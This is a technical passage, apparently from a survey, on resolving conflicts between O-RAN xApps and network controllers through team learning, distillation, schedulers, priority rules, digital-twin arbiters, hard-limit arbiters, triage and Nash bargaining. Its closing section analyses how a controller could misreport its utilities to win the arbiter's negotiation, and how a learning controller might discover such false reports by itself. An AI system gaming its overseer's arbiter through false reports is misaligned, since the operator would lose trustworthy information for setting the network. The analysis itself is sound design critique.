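All the guided searches are far better than random testing, so they are valuable for choosing joint tests. ZODIAC's lead is only 5 to 7 percentage points, compared with the "over 20%" in the abstract. That lead is smaller than the variation between runs of the best rival. ZODIAC was clearly better at ranking conflicts by severity, with an average rank correlation of 0.48 (1 would be a perfect ranking), while no rival exceeded 0.34. The hit rates don't measure how many kinds of conflict ZODIAC missed, because it searched only for those the team had defined.

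### Why a policy trained alone meets a different network

The same gap affects training. An xApp that learns by trial and reward fits its policy to the way the network responds during training. Let s be the state of the network, a the xApp's own action and b the action of another xApp. If the other xApp's parameters stay at a default b₀ during training, the probability of the next state s′ is:

P(s′ | s, a, b₀)

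After installation, it becomes:

Σ π(b | s) × P(s′ | s, a, b), summed over every possible b

Here π(b | s) is the probability that the other xApp chooses b in state s. A policy that is optimal for the first expression can be poor for the second. If the other xApp is still learning, π also changes, so the best response changes while the first xApp is trying to learn it.

*Team Learning-Based Resource Allocation for Open Radio Access Network (O-RAN)* (Zhang, Zhou and Erol-Kantarci, 2022) gives an example of a conflict between two xApps. A power xApp raises the transmit power on some PRBs to increase throughput. At the same moment, an allocation xApp assigns those PRBs to a user with little data to receive. The extra power then adds almost no throughput but still causes interference.

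Controllers that learn in the same network may still conflict if each one's reward covers only its own goal. *On the Necessity and Design of Coordination Mechanism for Cognitive Autonomous Networks* (2020) uses the Prisoner's Dilemma to argue that learned functions need coordination. Suppose two controllers each score 3 if both make small changes and 2 if both make large ones. If only one makes large changes, it scores 4 and the other scores 1. Each controller then scores higher by making large changes, whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 instead of the 3 they would get if both made small changes. The argument applies only where the payoffs have this structure, and an operator would need to establish whether its own controllers' payoffs do.

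### Sharing intentions and sharing rewards

Zhang and colleagues propose preventing conflicts through team learning, in which xApps exchange their planned actions. The power xApp first chooses a provisional action from the network state and sends it to the allocation xApp. The allocation xApp uses that action to choose how to assign the PRBs, then sends its choice back. The power xApp makes its final decision with a second neural network that takes this choice into account.

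The team learning simulation covered four base stations and 30 users for 20,000 steps of 100 milliseconds, or about 33 minutes. The baseline was two xApps that learned in the same simulated network without exchanging messages. With users moving at 20 m/s, team learning raised throughput by 4.6% when each user's traffic averaged 4 Mbit/s and by 8.8% at 6 Mbit/s. At the higher load, it also cut the share of dropped packets by 64.8%. The benefit grew with load because a lightly loaded network can deliver its traffic even with a poor allocation.

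Both xApps had the same goal, total throughput, so the experiment shows that exchanging intentions helps cooperating xApps avoid interfering with each other, but it does not test opposed goals. An energy-saving xApp could receive a throughput xApp's plan and still counteract it to pursue its own goal. The experiment also tested only two xApps. A third xApp would need a place in the order of messages, and every extra exchange would take time from a control loop that may last only 10 milliseconds.

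Mwanje took a different approach, cooperative learning, in which a function's reward reflects its peers' metrics as well as its own. In *Concurrent cooperative games for coordinating SON functions in cognitive cellular networks*, Mwanje and Mitschele-Thiel (2015) considered conflicts inevitable among functions that learn to adjust the same or related parameters. Mwanje developed cooperative learning in his thesis and published a later version in 2018 as synchronised cooperative learning.

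Suppose a larger handover offset improves the load balancer's score by 3 and worsens the handover optimiser's by 5. A balancer that learns only from its own score will choose the larger offset. If its reward is the sum of both scores, the larger offset gives a reward of −2, and the balancer learns to avoid it. Synchronisation matters because a peer's score shows the effect of the balancer's action only if no other function changed the network in the meantime.

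This approach can handle opposed goals, but someone has to decide how much each goal counts. If the operator counted the handover score at half its value, the larger offset would earn +0.5 and the balancer would choose it again.

### One merged model, or a scheduler

An operator can also buy finished xApps and train a single replacement from their behaviour. *xApp Distillation* (Erdol, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two xApps. Both controlled handovers, while one also controlled PRB allocation and the other transmit power, so they conflicted both directly and indirectly.

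After training the two xApps separately, the team ran each one in the target network for 10,000 steps and recorded the network states and the xApp's responses. A new neural network, called the student, then learned to reproduce these responses. It had separate outputs for handovers, PRBs and power, and learned each output only from the xApps that controlled that parameter.

The student learned from the scores each xApp gives to all possible actions, not just from the action the xApp chose. These scores are converted into probabilities, and a setting called the temperature, here 20, brings those probabilities closer together. If an xApp scores two actions 10 and 8, the usual conversion gives probabilities of 88% and 12%. At a temperature of 20, they become about 52% and 48%, so the student also learns how highly the xApp rated the second action.

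Over 50,000 steps in a simulated area of 250 by 250 metres, users received less than 10 Mbit/s one sixth as often with the distilled model as with team learning. At 50 Mbit/s, the distilled model had a third fewer outages than the separately trained xApps. In the journal version, Erdol, Wang and colleagues (2025) also report that other methods caused up to six times as many outages.

Part of that advantage may come from the comparison itself, because both rival arrangements had to follow a simple mitigation rule. The rule discards one of two clashing commands and undoes a change if performance then falls. The figures therefore reflect both the benefit of distillation and any harm the rule did to the rival arrangements' performance.

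Distillation removes the direct conflict, because a single program issues one handover command. It may not remove the indirect conflict. The student copies its PRB decisions from one xApp and its power decisions from the other, and each xApp was trained without the other. Combining their policies in one model does not by itself make them compatible. The experiment also did not test opposed goals, because both xApps had the same reward, which favoured a fair distribution of data rates.

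In *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler*, Cinemre, Mahmoodi and Farzaneh (2025) leave the xApps unchanged and train a scheduler to choose which should be active under current conditions. Vendors do not have to retrain anything, but the scheduler has to learn when each xApp does well.

A scheduler that chooses between two xApps adds little if one of them is nearly always the better choice, so an operator should first compare the scheduler with running that xApp alone. A larger pool, which could include simple rule-based programs, gives the scheduler an alternative when both trained xApps do badly.

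### Rival vendors, newcomers and changed conditions

Joint training may be impossible in an open market. Fifty vendors form 1,225 pairs, and each vendor may be reluctant to show its software to a rival. Brach del Prever and colleagues object to team learning on the grounds that vendors publish xApps they have trained individually. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the non-real-time RIC could collect the information and train the models on its own servers. Vendors would then not need to deal with each other, but they would have to supply models that the operator can retrain and that can use another xApp's messages. An operator might be able to require this in a contract, although it is a much larger demand than asking for a finished program.

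The methods differ in how much they ask of vendors and in how much work a newcomer causes:

| Method | What vendors must supply | When a new xApp arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Team learning | Trainable xApps that exchange intended actions | Existing xApps need a new input and more training |
| Shared rewards | Trainable controllers whose metrics the others can use | Existing controllers must learn how they affect the newcomer |
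| Distillation | Finished xApps, with scores for the possible actions | The operator retrains the merged model |
| Scheduler | Finished xApps | The operator retrains the scheduler |

Distillation still depends on vendors to some extent. Erdol and colleagues assume that the operator knows nothing about a model's internal parameters, but the student learns from scores for all the possible actions, which an xApp does not reveal if it sends only its chosen command. They say that simple rule-based programs can also act as teachers, although distilling from them worked less well. A vendor might also object to a customer copying its product's behaviour into a replacement.

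Retraining for every new xApp is a burden, but how large a burden depends on the method. Erdol and colleagues trained the original xApps for 100,000 episodes, whereas the student learned from 10,000 recorded steps. Repeating the student's training may be practical for a handful of xApps, but it would be harder with hundreds, each updated on its own schedule. A single program for a whole network would also have to handle a vast number of possible states and actions, which is why Brach del Prever and colleagues consider one algorithm for thousands of network components unfeasible. A scheduler is easier to extend because the xApps stay separate, though it too has to learn when a new xApp is useful.

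Changed conditions are a problem for every method that learns in advance. Team learning kept its advantage at several traffic loads and at speeds of up to 30 m/s, but its xApps learned from scratch in each experiment, so the results do not show how a team trained at one load would perform at another. Erdol and colleagues report distillation results for only one simulated area. Training on more varied conditions should help, and a search such as ZODIAC could find difficult ones to include.

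The possibility of changed conditions is a reason to repeat the tests, but not to prefer separately trained xApps, which have no guarantee against such changes either. Brach del Prever and colleagues treat many unusual decisions as a sign that a profile no longer matches the network and needs replacing. An operator can see that sign only after the xApps have started acting in the new conditions, and at that point something still has to decide which of their commands take effect.

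## How does an arbiter choose between clashing requests?

The simplest arbiter follows a ranking of controllers that the operator has set in advance. If two requests clash, it grants the one from the higher-ranked controller, regardless of the values requested. More elaborate arbiters compare the controllers' targets, predict the result of each request, or search for a setting of their own. These methods need more information, some of which may be wrong or unavailable.

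### Fixed priority

Adamczyk and Kliks's framework, described earlier, also blocks the losing xApp for a cooldown period. In their later study, *ACCoRD*, the block lasts 10 seconds. The xApps in that study act about once a second, so the loser misses about ten turns, including any in which its request would not have clashed with another.

A priority rule is fast and needs no model of the network. *xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2024) reports that its software identifies the type of a conflict in 0.4 to 0.5 milliseconds. A priority arbiter then only has to compare two ranks.

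An arbiter that ranks controllers in the wrong order can be worse than no arbiter. *ACCoRD* calculates a penalty for a simulated network by adding up ping-pong handovers, link failures and blocked calls, with weights of 0.05, 0.4 and 0.4. Ranking handover optimisation above load balancing lowered the penalty by about 3 to 4% compared with no arbiter. The opposite ranking raised it by 3 to 9%, depending on the number of users.

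The best ranking may also change with conditions. In *QACM*, Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2024) give the example of an energy-saving xApp and a handover optimiser that both set transmit power. When many calls are dropping, the operator may want to favour the handover optimiser even if energy saving normally comes first. In their survey, Wadud and colleagues add that learned controllers with competing goals can reach unstable equilibria that static priority rules cannot resolve. A cooldown interrupts such a clash without changing either goal.

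### Does the clash need an arbiter at all?

A priority rule rejects one of two requests even when a single setting would satisfy both controllers. Zolghadr and colleagues propose checking for such a setting first, in the compatibility study mentioned earlier. They model each controller as having a target r for a KPI and a tolerance δ. The controller does nothing while the KPI stays between r − δ and r + δ, and acts when it leaves that range. Two controllers that monitor the same KPI are compatible if their ranges overlap:

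|r₁ − r₂| ≤ δ₁ + δ₂

Suppose a throughput controller has a target of 35.5 Mbps, an energy-saving controller has a target of 20.5 Mbps, and each has a tolerance of 10 Mbps. The first accepts 25.5 to 45.5 Mbps and the second 10.5 to 30.5 Mbps. The targets are 15 Mbps apart, which is less than the combined tolerance of 20 Mbps, so the controllers are compatible. Any throughput from 25.5 to 30.5 Mbps satisfies both.

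With more than two controllers, the arbiter only has to check that every pair of ranges overlaps. The highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit each belong to some controller, and if those two controllers' ranges overlap, all the ranges share at least one value. Twenty controllers therefore need 190 simple comparisons for each KPI they share. If every pair overlaps, the arbiter lets all the controllers change the parameter freely. Otherwise, it falls back on fixed priority.

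Zolghadr and colleagues simulated one 4G cell in which both controllers monitored throughput and changed the number of available PRBs every 100 milliseconds. They measured how far throughput fell outside each controller's range, as a percentage of the nearest limit, and averaged this over time and across both controllers. With tolerances of 10 Mbps, sharing kept this average below 0.2% when the targets were at most 17 Mbps apart.

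Another test compared sharing directly with priority. The two controllers' targets were 7 Mbps apart, each with a tolerance of 11 Mbps, so their ranges overlapped from 37 to 52 Mbps. With 50 or more users, each requesting 1 Mbps, the figure was about 0.2% with sharing and about 4% when energy saving had priority. Because this is an average over two controllers, 4% could mean that the winner was always satisfied and the loser was 8% outside its range, for instance at 34 Mbps when its minimum was 37.

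Compatible goals could not always be met. With 30 users or fewer, total demand was at most 30 Mbps, so no setting could raise throughput to 37 Mbps, and violations were high under every policy. In the first test, when the targets were between 18 and 20 Mbps apart, the shared range was less than 2 Mbps wide. The base station had only six PRB settings, none of which produced a throughput in that range, and violations rose to about 5.8%.

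The test has a larger gap when controllers monitor different KPIs. A controller with a target for energy use and one with a target for throughput have no KPI in common, so they pass automatically, even if no setting can meet both targets. Zolghadr and colleagues leave such coupled goals to future work. Two copies of the same controller also always pass, even though they can overshoot together, as calculated earlier. The test also requires the operator to know each controller's target and tolerance. A rule-based controller has them written into its rules, but a learned policy may have no such range for its vendor to declare.

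### Searching for a compromise value

When two controllers request different values of one parameter, a third value may suit both. The QACM arbiter of Wadud and colleagues searches for one. Every xApp has a minimum acceptable level for its KPI, and the arbiter needs a prediction of that KPI for each candidate value. It converts the KPIs to a common scale, measured in standard deviations from their mean, and calculates:

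cost = 1,000 × (weighted sum of shortfalls) − (number of satisfied xApps)²

The shortfall is how far an xApp falls below its minimum. The weights reflect the operator's priorities and add up to 1. The arbiter applies the value with the lowest cost.

In the paper's first case, the first xApp's KPI is best when the parameter is 18, and the second's when it is 25. With equal weights, the arbiter chose about 27, where both xApps met their minimum. A bargaining rule gave about 23, where only the first xApp did. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the arbiter chose about 25, where both did again.

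27 is an odd compromise because it lies beyond both xApps' preferred values. If the first xApp's KPI keeps falling after its peak at 18, both xApps do better at 25 than at 27. The formula gives both values the same score, −4, because it ignores any improvement above the minimum. The weights also have no effect once every xApp is satisfied, so the choice of 27 over 25 must come from how the software breaks ties.

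The factor of 1,000 can also defeat the stated aim of satisfying as many xApps as possible. Suppose three xApps have equal weights. One setting satisfies two of them and leaves the third 0.5 short, which gives a cost of 166.7 − 4 = 162.7. Another leaves all three 0.1 short, which gives a cost of 100. The arbiter would choose the second setting, even though it satisfies none of them. The researchers chose this factor because the shortfalls in their data were very small, so an operator would have to adjust the factor to suit its own data.

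When the arbiter cannot satisfy every xApp, the one left unsatisfied is often the one whose requirements differ most from the others'. In one case, three xApps had their best values at 0, 20 and −45. With equal weights, the arbiter chose about 23, which satisfied only the first two. When the third had a weight of 0.7, the arbiter chose about 5, which left the second unsatisfied instead.

A compromise can also create a new conflict. The value of 27 that satisfied the first pair pushed a third xApp, which did not control the parameter, below its minimum. When the researchers reran the arbiter with all three xApps, it kept 27 because two were still satisfied.

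These cases use bell-shaped curves generated by formulas. Neural networks trained on data from those curves explained 95 to 99% of the variation, but in a live network the curves would shift with traffic and users' positions. *ACCoRD* argues that the method is impractical with several vendors because it needs inputs that xApps do not normally provide. If vendors supplied the predictions, they might have a reason to misreport them.

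### Trying each request in a digital twin

A digital twin can supply the predictions without the vendors' help. *COMIX* (Giannopoulos, Spantideas and colleagues, 2025) runs each clashing request in the twin, scores the results and applies the request with the higher score. Its two xApps both set the power of radio units, but one had learned to maximise the data rate and the other the data rate per watt.

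The operator chooses what the score measures. The researchers tested five policies: the highest total data rate, the lowest power, the best ratio of the two, the fewest users below 2 Mbps, and the fewest users below 2 Mbps per watt. Under the last two, if both requests leave the same number of users below 2 Mbps, the arbiter applies the one that uses less power. For example, if both leave five users below 2 Mbps, but one uses 3 watts and the other 2 watts, they score −5.95 and −5.88, and the arbiter applies the second because its score is higher.

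The team ran 200 simulated episodes of 100 steps each. All five policies used less power than a network without an arbiter, where the latest command overrode earlier ones. Only the first policy also achieved a higher data rate.

The arbiter chose the energy-efficiency xApp in the vast majority of its decisions. The network without an arbiter in effect chose between the two xApps at random, so much of the saving probably came from choosing the energy-efficiency xApp more often. A fixed rule favouring it might have saved nearly as much power without a twin.

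The twin was also unusually accurate because it was the same software used to train both xApps. The results therefore show what an arbiter can do with a nearly perfect model of the network.

### When the twin is wrong

*Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* tests what happens when the twin no longer matches the network. An energy-saving xApp requests a transmit power of 10 dBm (0.01 watts), and a coverage xApp requests 46 dBm (about 40 watts). The arbiter can choose either value or one of 19 values between them. The twin predicts the utility of each choice, defined as throughput in Mbit/s minus a weight times the power in watts.

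After each decision, the arbiter compares the predicted utility with the utility it observes and updates a running average of the error:

new average = 0.7 × old average + 0.3 × latest error

While the average error is below 1, the arbiter follows the twin. Otherwise, it uses the setting that has achieved the highest utility on the live network so far. If the error jumps from 0 to 2 and stays there, the average is 0.6 after one step and 1.02 after two, so the arbiter stops following the twin at the next decision. A constant error of 0.9 would never trigger the switch, because the average would stay below 1.

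In the simulation, the central cell of seven used the arbiter, and the twin's value for the neighbouring cells' power was wrong by up to 10 dB. With a 10 dB error and a low energy weight, an arbiter that always relied on the twin, as COMIX does, lost 11.19 units of utility compared with the best setting, and throughput across the seven cells was about 53 Mbit/s. The arbiter with the error check lost 0.55 units, and throughput was about 64 Mbit/s.

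The test favoured the fallback. Each run began with ten steps in which the twin was accurate, so the arbiter could find the best setting before the twin drifted. After that, the twin changed but the simulated live network did not. In practice, a twin may go wrong because the network has changed, and then the old setting may be wrong too. The researchers also picked the threshold of 1 from five candidates using the same runs they report as results.

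The arbiter's record of the best setting never expires. Suppose a setting achieves a utility of 64 when interference is low, and interference then rises so much that no setting can exceed 50. No later result can replace that record, so the arbiter keeps falling back on the old setting. The paper acknowledges that a fast-changing network would need a way to age old records or explore new settings.

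The switch could itself cause an oscillation, because the arbiter measures the twin's error only for the setting in use. If the twin is accurate for the fallback setting but wrong for the one it recommends, the average error falls during the fallback, the arbiter returns to the twin, and the error rises again.

The same experiment offers a useful comparison with fixed priority. It measures losses as a share of the gap between the best and worst settings, averaged over all levels of drift and seven energy weights:

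| Rule | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Follow the twin, with the error check | 1.7% |
| Always grant the energy-saving request | 4.6% |
| Always use the midpoint | 5.3% |
| Always follow the twin | 15.9% |
| Always grant the coverage request | 66.5% |

A fixed ranking with the right winner did better than an unchecked twin, while the opposite ranking did far worse than anything else.

### Arbiters that learn

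A learned arbiter finds out by trial and reward which decisions work, so it does not need a digital twin or explicit predictions. Iacoboaiea and colleagues used reinforcement learning to coordinate SON functions before O-RAN existed.

The arbiter in *ACCoRD* is a neural network that receives up to three clashing requests, along with 11 figures on the state of the cell and its users. It can accept each request, reject it and start a cooldown, or move the parameter up or down by one step. Its reward depends on how the numbers of ping-pong handovers, link failures and blocked calls change after the decision. It trained for 10,000 simulated seconds and was then tested for 1,000 seconds with each of 36 different placements of users.

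The table gives the average penalty, calculated with the weights described under fixed priority. Lower is better.

| Arbiter | 57 users | 76 users | 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 303.0 | 424.5 | 583.5 |
| Load balancing has priority | 330.4 | 448.8 | 603.0 |
| Handover optimisation has priority | 292.1 | 412.8 | 568.6 |
| Learned | 297.7 | 402.8 | 549.9 |

The learned arbiter did 2% worse than the better fixed ranking with 57 users, 2% better with 76 and 3% better with 100. The paper reports no measure of spread for these averages, so it is hard to judge how reliable such small differences are. The arbiter might also do better if it were trained with the test's weights. Its training weighted the three kinds of event equally, while the test counted a ping-pong as only an eighth of a link failure or a blocked call.

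Such an arbiter may simply add one more opaque controller. It pursues its own goal in a closed loop, so it is a controller too, and any xApps that keep learning will adapt to its decisions as they adapt to one another's. An operator that could not predict how two controllers would behave would now have to predict three.

But this arbiter is easier to supervise than a vendor's xApp. The operator owns it, can log every request and decision, and can retrain it with a different reward. It acts only on detected conflicts and can take only four actions. The researchers could also describe what it had learned in the run with the lowest penalty among those with 76 users. It blocked all clashing changes to the handover offset, and it either rejected changes to hysteresis and time-to-trigger or raised these parameters by one step.

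An engineer could write that policy down as a few fixed rules, which would be easier to test than the neural network, though other runs may have produced different policies. The learned arbiter gained 2 to 3% over a fixed ranking, and an operator could reasonably decide that this is not worth the extra uncertainty.

### Hard limits with a safe fallback

None of these arbiters guarantees a minimum level of service. *xTRUCE* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) starts from limits that no request can override. Its xApps, some of which run on large language models, can submit only KPI targets, not commands, and the arbiter calculates the settings.

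The arbiter distinguishes three layers. Physical limits, such as a cell's maximum power, always apply. So do the operator's rules, such as a minimum of 2 Mbps for certain protected users and a limit on how much power can change from one interval to the next. The arbiter can relax only the third layer, the xApps' targets.

If the arbiter cannot meet every firm target, it first minimises the shortfall in the highest priority class. It then holds that result fixed and does the same for the next class. Within a class, it minimises the sum of the squared shortfalls, which spreads the shortfall across users. If two equally weighted users must together fall 6 Mbps short, giving one the whole shortfall gives a sum of 6² = 36, while splitting it equally gives 3² + 3² = 18. Among the remaining settings, the arbiter favours those that come closest to the softer targets and change least from the previous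 interval.

All this has to finish within a time limit. If it does not, the arbiter takes the first available option from this list:

1. A checked setting from a partly finished calculation, in the intervals when the arbiter also reviews which cells are on and which users they serve
2. The previous setting, if it still meets all the limits
3. A cautious baseline setting that uses as little power as the limits allow

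Every setting the arbiter can choose meets the limits, whatever the xApps request, as long as the baseline is safe. If protected users move behind a building and no permitted power can give them 2 Mbps, no safe setting exists and the guarantee no longer holds. The baseline also needs its own, simpler calculation in every interval.

Xia and colleagues tested the arbiter in a simulation of four cells and 20 users, with increasingly corrupted requests. The arbiter never broke a physical limit or left a protected user below 2 Mbps. A simpler arbiter that only scaled requests down to the physical limits left at least one protected user below that rate in 65 to 92% of intervals. However, the team had selected simulations in which the protected rates were physically achievable, so the first arbiter's perfect record mainly confirms that the software implements its design correctly.

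Strict priorities made little difference in an overload test. The protected users' target was 3 Mbps, while the target for the other users, in the next priority class, rose to 24 Mbps. With strict priorities, the arbiter kept the protected users' shortfall close to zero, and the others fell 21.7 Mbps short. When all targets had the same priority, the protected users fell about 0.1 Mbps short, and the others gained at most 0.7 Mbps.

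Speed is a more serious problem. With a one-second limit, the arbiter finished its full calculation in every interval for one cell with five users, but in only 71% of intervals for six cells with 30 users. In a test on a real radio link with one cell, four 5G devices and a 0.1-second limit, the median calculation took 13.3 milliseconds, but 58 of 540 calculations were late and another 33 produced no verified result. The arbiter therefore used a fallback in 17% of intervals.

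It also sends each xApp a certificate stating which of its targets it missed, by how much, and which limits prevented it from meeting them. AURA's arbiter similarly gives a reason for each rejection. Xia and colleagues measured how much the certificates help when two xApps running on language models start with impossible targets. Over 16 rounds, the service-quality xApp's target remained unmet in 24% of rounds with certificates, 79% when the xApp was told only whether it had succeeded, and 99% with no feedback. For the energy-saving xApp, the figures were 29%, 82% and 96%.

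### Leaving some conflicts alone

Every intervention takes computing time and may disrupt control loops that are working. In their triage study, Wadud and colleagues estimate whether a conflict is worth that cost. The arbiter first estimates the loss if it does nothing:

loss = severity × KPI damage × context × history

Severity comes from profiles of each xApp running alone, as in PACIFISTA. The context factor grows with the duration and extent of the damage, the importance of the KPI and the load on the system. The history factor ranges from 0 to 2, rising if similar conflicts caused harm before and falling if they resolved themselves.

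The arbiter then calculates the net benefit of each of six possible remedies, including priority and QACM, by subtracting the remaining loss and the overhead of intervening. It intervenes if the best net benefit is above 0.18 and the estimate is certain enough, and it tolerates the conflict if the best net benefit is below −0.02. Otherwise it waits and checks again, but it has to act after two postponements or 20 milliseconds.

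Because the arbiter multiplies by severity, a low severity score can delay intervention even when the damage is serious. The load-balancing and energy-saving xApps had a severity of 0.018. With the published coefficients, the context factor cannot exceed 2.25, so even with maximum damage and the worst possible history, the estimated loss is at most 0.018 × 1 × 2.25 × 2 = 0.081. The net benefit therefore cannot reach 0.18, and the arbiter would intervene between these two only after postponing twice, however much harm it observed. Solo profiles miss interactions, so a low severity score is a weak reason to discount damage that has already appeared.

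Thirty simulations with four xApps produced an average of 118 conflicts each. The arbiter postponed 67% of them, tolerated 13% and intervened in 20%. Nearly half of the interventions happened only because the arbiter had used up its postponements. A wait of 20 milliseconds is also too short to gather new evidence from many KPIs, since a handover optimiser may need a minute of data.

| Policy | Interventions per simulation | Net benefit per intervention | Net benefit per conflict |
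|---|---|---|---|
| Always intervene | 118.3 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Triage | 23.4 | 0.132 | 0.027 |
| Intervene whenever the net benefit is positive | 53.0 | 0.103 | 0.047 |

The paper emphasises that triage achieved 3.9 times as much net benefit per intervention as always intervening. But it achieved less net benefit per conflict, and that figure already subtracts the cost of intervening, so fewer interventions are not an additional advantage. On the study's own measure, the best policy was to intervene whenever the expected benefit exceeded the cost. All these benefits are the model's estimates. The team did not rerun the network to check whether the interventions helped or whether the conflicts left alone did harm.

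### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Information needed | Speed | Guarantee | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority | A ranking of controllers | Comparison of two ranks | None on service | The lower-ranked controller |
| Compatibility test | Targets and tolerances | One comparison per pair and shared KPI | An overlap exists for each shared KPI, but may be unattainable | Nobody if goals are compatible and attainable; otherwise as under priority |
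| Compromise value | KPI predictions, minimum levels, weights | One prediction per xApp and candidate value | None if predictions are wrong | Often the xApp whose needs differ most |
| Digital twin | An accurate model of the network | One twin run per request | None if the twin is wrong | The xApp whose request scores lower |
| Twin with error check | A twin and live results | 21 twin predictions per decision | None; limits the loss if an earlier setting still works | Depends on the energy weight |
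| Learned arbiter | Training in a network or simulator | Estimated at a few milliseconds or less | None | Load balancing, in the run examined |
| Hard limits with fallback | A model of limits and KPIs, priority classes | Median of 13 milliseconds with one cell; sometimes over 100 | Limits hold if a safe baseline exists | The lowest priority class |
| Triage | Severity scores, estimates of costs and benefits | A few calculations per remedy; not timed | None | Whoever bears the conflicts left alone |

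## What if controllers bargain, and one misreports what it wants?

An arbiter that looks for a compromise has to know how well each possible setting would suit each controller. It can predict this itself, for instance with a digital twin, or it can ask the controllers. *RAN Cognitive Controller* (Banerjee, Mwanje and Carle, 2020) describes an arbiter that asks, which is the "Controller" of the title. Asking spares the operator from needing access to the vendors' software, but a vendor can benefit if its controller gives false answers.

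### The setting with the highest product

In this scheme, only the arbiter may change parameters. Each learned controller sends it a preferred range, meaning the parameter values that keep the controller's KPI within a set percentage of its best, and a utility function that rates every value of the parameter on a common scale, such as 0 to 10. The common scale is necessary because one controller may measure success in Mbit/s and another in failed handovers.

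Each controller recalculates its range at regular intervals. If the range has changed, the controller requests a new setting, and the arbiter collects fresh reports from all the controllers. The arbiter multiplies the reported utilities for each candidate value and applies the value with the highest product. Economists call this product Nash social welfare.

Suppose a handover optimiser, A, and a load balancer, B, share an offset with three possible values:

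| Offset | A's utility | B's true utility | Product | B's false report | Product with the false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 dB | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| 0 dB | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| +4 dB | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

If both report accurately, the arbiter chooses 0 dB.

*Coordination, Trust and Orchestration of Cognitive, Open, Multi-Vendor Network Automation Functions* (Banerjee, 2023) explains why the arbiter multiplies the utilities instead of adding them. Adding ranks utilities of 100 and 1 above 50 and 50, although one controller gets almost nothing. Maximising the lowest utility avoids this, but it ranks 25 and 25 above 24 and 76, so one controller loses 51 units for the other to gain one. Multiplying gives the more sensible ranking in both cases, since 50 × 50 = 2,500 exceeds 100 × 1 = 100, and 24 × 76 = 1,824 exceeds 25 × 25 = 625.

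The product also protects against a crude form of exaggeration. If a controller multiplies all its ratings by ten, every product rises tenfold and the choice stays the same. If the ratings were added instead, that controller would dominate. But any controller can veto a value by rating it zero, which makes the product zero.

*Game theoretic Conflict Resolution Mechanism for Cognitive Autonomous Networks* (2020) presents bargaining as the optimal way to resolve any type of conflict among any number of controllers. "Optimal" here can only mean that the result maximizes the product of the utilities the controllers report.

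The first radio test was also easy. Banerjee and colleagues simulated five cells in part of Hamburg with 100 stationary users. A load balancer and a coverage controller shared control of the central cell's transmit power. The arbiter chose 66 dBm, where their utilities were 0.998 and 0.986 out of 1, so each was within 2% of its maximum. That power is about 4,000 watts, a hundred times the 46 dBm at which a later version of the simulation started. It is implausible for a transmitter, unless the figure includes the focusing effect of the antenna.

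### More say for the controller with more at stake

The plain product treats all controllers equally, even if a parameter takes one controller's KPI from its best value to its worst and barely affects another's. Banerjee, Mwanje and Carle, in *Optimal configuration determination in Cognitive Autonomous Networks*, therefore give each controller a weight and maximise:

(A's utility)^(A's weight) × (B's utility)^(B's weight)

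The weights add up to 1. This is the Eisenberg–Gale solution, which comes from a market model in which buyers with fixed budgets divide up goods. A controller's weight corresponds to a buyer's budget.

The weights come from Shapley values, a method of dividing credit among the members of a team according to what each adds. Here the team consists of the parameters that affect one controller's KPI. Starting from the best settings, the method varies one group of parameters at a time and measures how far the KPI can fall, as a share of its full range. If v is this share and the KPI depends on two parameters, p1 and p2, then:

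weight of p1 = ½ × (1 + v(p1) − v(p2))

In the paper's worked example, two controllers share p1. For the first, v(p1) is 0.633 and v(p2) is 0.955, so p1 gets a weight of 0.339. The second controller's KPI depends on p1 and p3, with v(p1) = 1 and v(p3) = 0, so p1 gets a weight of 1. Rescaled to sum to 1, these weights are 0.25 and 0.75. The plain product is highest at p1 = 40, while the weighted product is highest at p1 = 46, which is closer to the second controller's best value of 50.

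The weight of zero for p3 is misleading because the method varies p3 only when p1 is 50, where the formula for the second KPI gives the same result for any value of p3. At p1 = 90, raising p3 from 20 to 60 would lift the KPI from 0.14 to 0.80.

Banerjee and colleagues report that the weights lowered the first controller's utility by 2.4% and raised the second's by 10.1%, for an overall improvement of 7.7%. These figures are percentage points on a utility scale from 0 to 1. According to the paper's formulas, the first controller's utility falls from 0.162 to 0.139, a loss of 14%, and the second's rises from 0.88 to 0.98, a gain of 11%. The overall figure is the change in the sum of the two utilities, a measure that Banerjee rejected in favour of the product. Any move away from 40 lowers the unweighted product. An arbiter that maximised the sum directly would choose 49 and reach a slightly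 higher sum than the weighted arbiter does.

In the Hamburg simulation, the weights raised the power from 64 to 66 dBm and improved the overall result by 2%. Banerjee's dissertation repeats the test with four controllers and reports an improvement of 9.18%, which is also a total. Coverage gained 12.99 points and load balancing 6.35, while handover optimisation lost 1.4 and energy saving 8.76. The average gain per controller was 2.3 points. Energy saving lost the most, as one would expect, because the arbiter had raised the power from 64 to 70 dBm, a fourfold increase in watts.

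Each calculation took at most 0.35 milliseconds, and the controllers checked their ranges only every two minutes, so speed is not an obstacle. The source of the weights is a bigger concern, because controllers may calculate their own and a vendor could therefore distort two figures. The operator can override the weights.

### What a false report achieves

In the offset example, suppose B reports 0.01, 0.1 and 0.8 instead of its true utilities. The highest product is now at +4 dB, so B's true utility rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and A's falls from 0.6 to 0.2. A less extreme report would also work. If B rates the other two offsets accurately, any figure below about 0.27 for 0 dB is enough.

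Changing the formula would not help in this case. With B's false report, the sums are 0.91, 0.70 and 1.00 and the lowest utilities are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2, so both rules that Banerjee rejected would also select +4 dB.

A's vendor could retaliate by having A report 0.9, 0.05 and 0.01. The products would then be 0.009, 0.005 and 0.008, and the arbiter would select −4 dB, the worst offset for B. The setting would then depend on which controller distorts its reports more, and the arbiter would no longer have the information it needs to find a compromise.

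Banerjee argues that vendors have a motive to misreport, because a newcomer to an open market has to advertise that its product is better than its rivals'. A controller that wins every negotiation will score very well on its own KPI. Misreporting might even arise without any vendor intending it. If a controller learns by trial and reward, is free to choose its own reports and is rewarded only for its own KPI, it could discover that false reports increase its reward.

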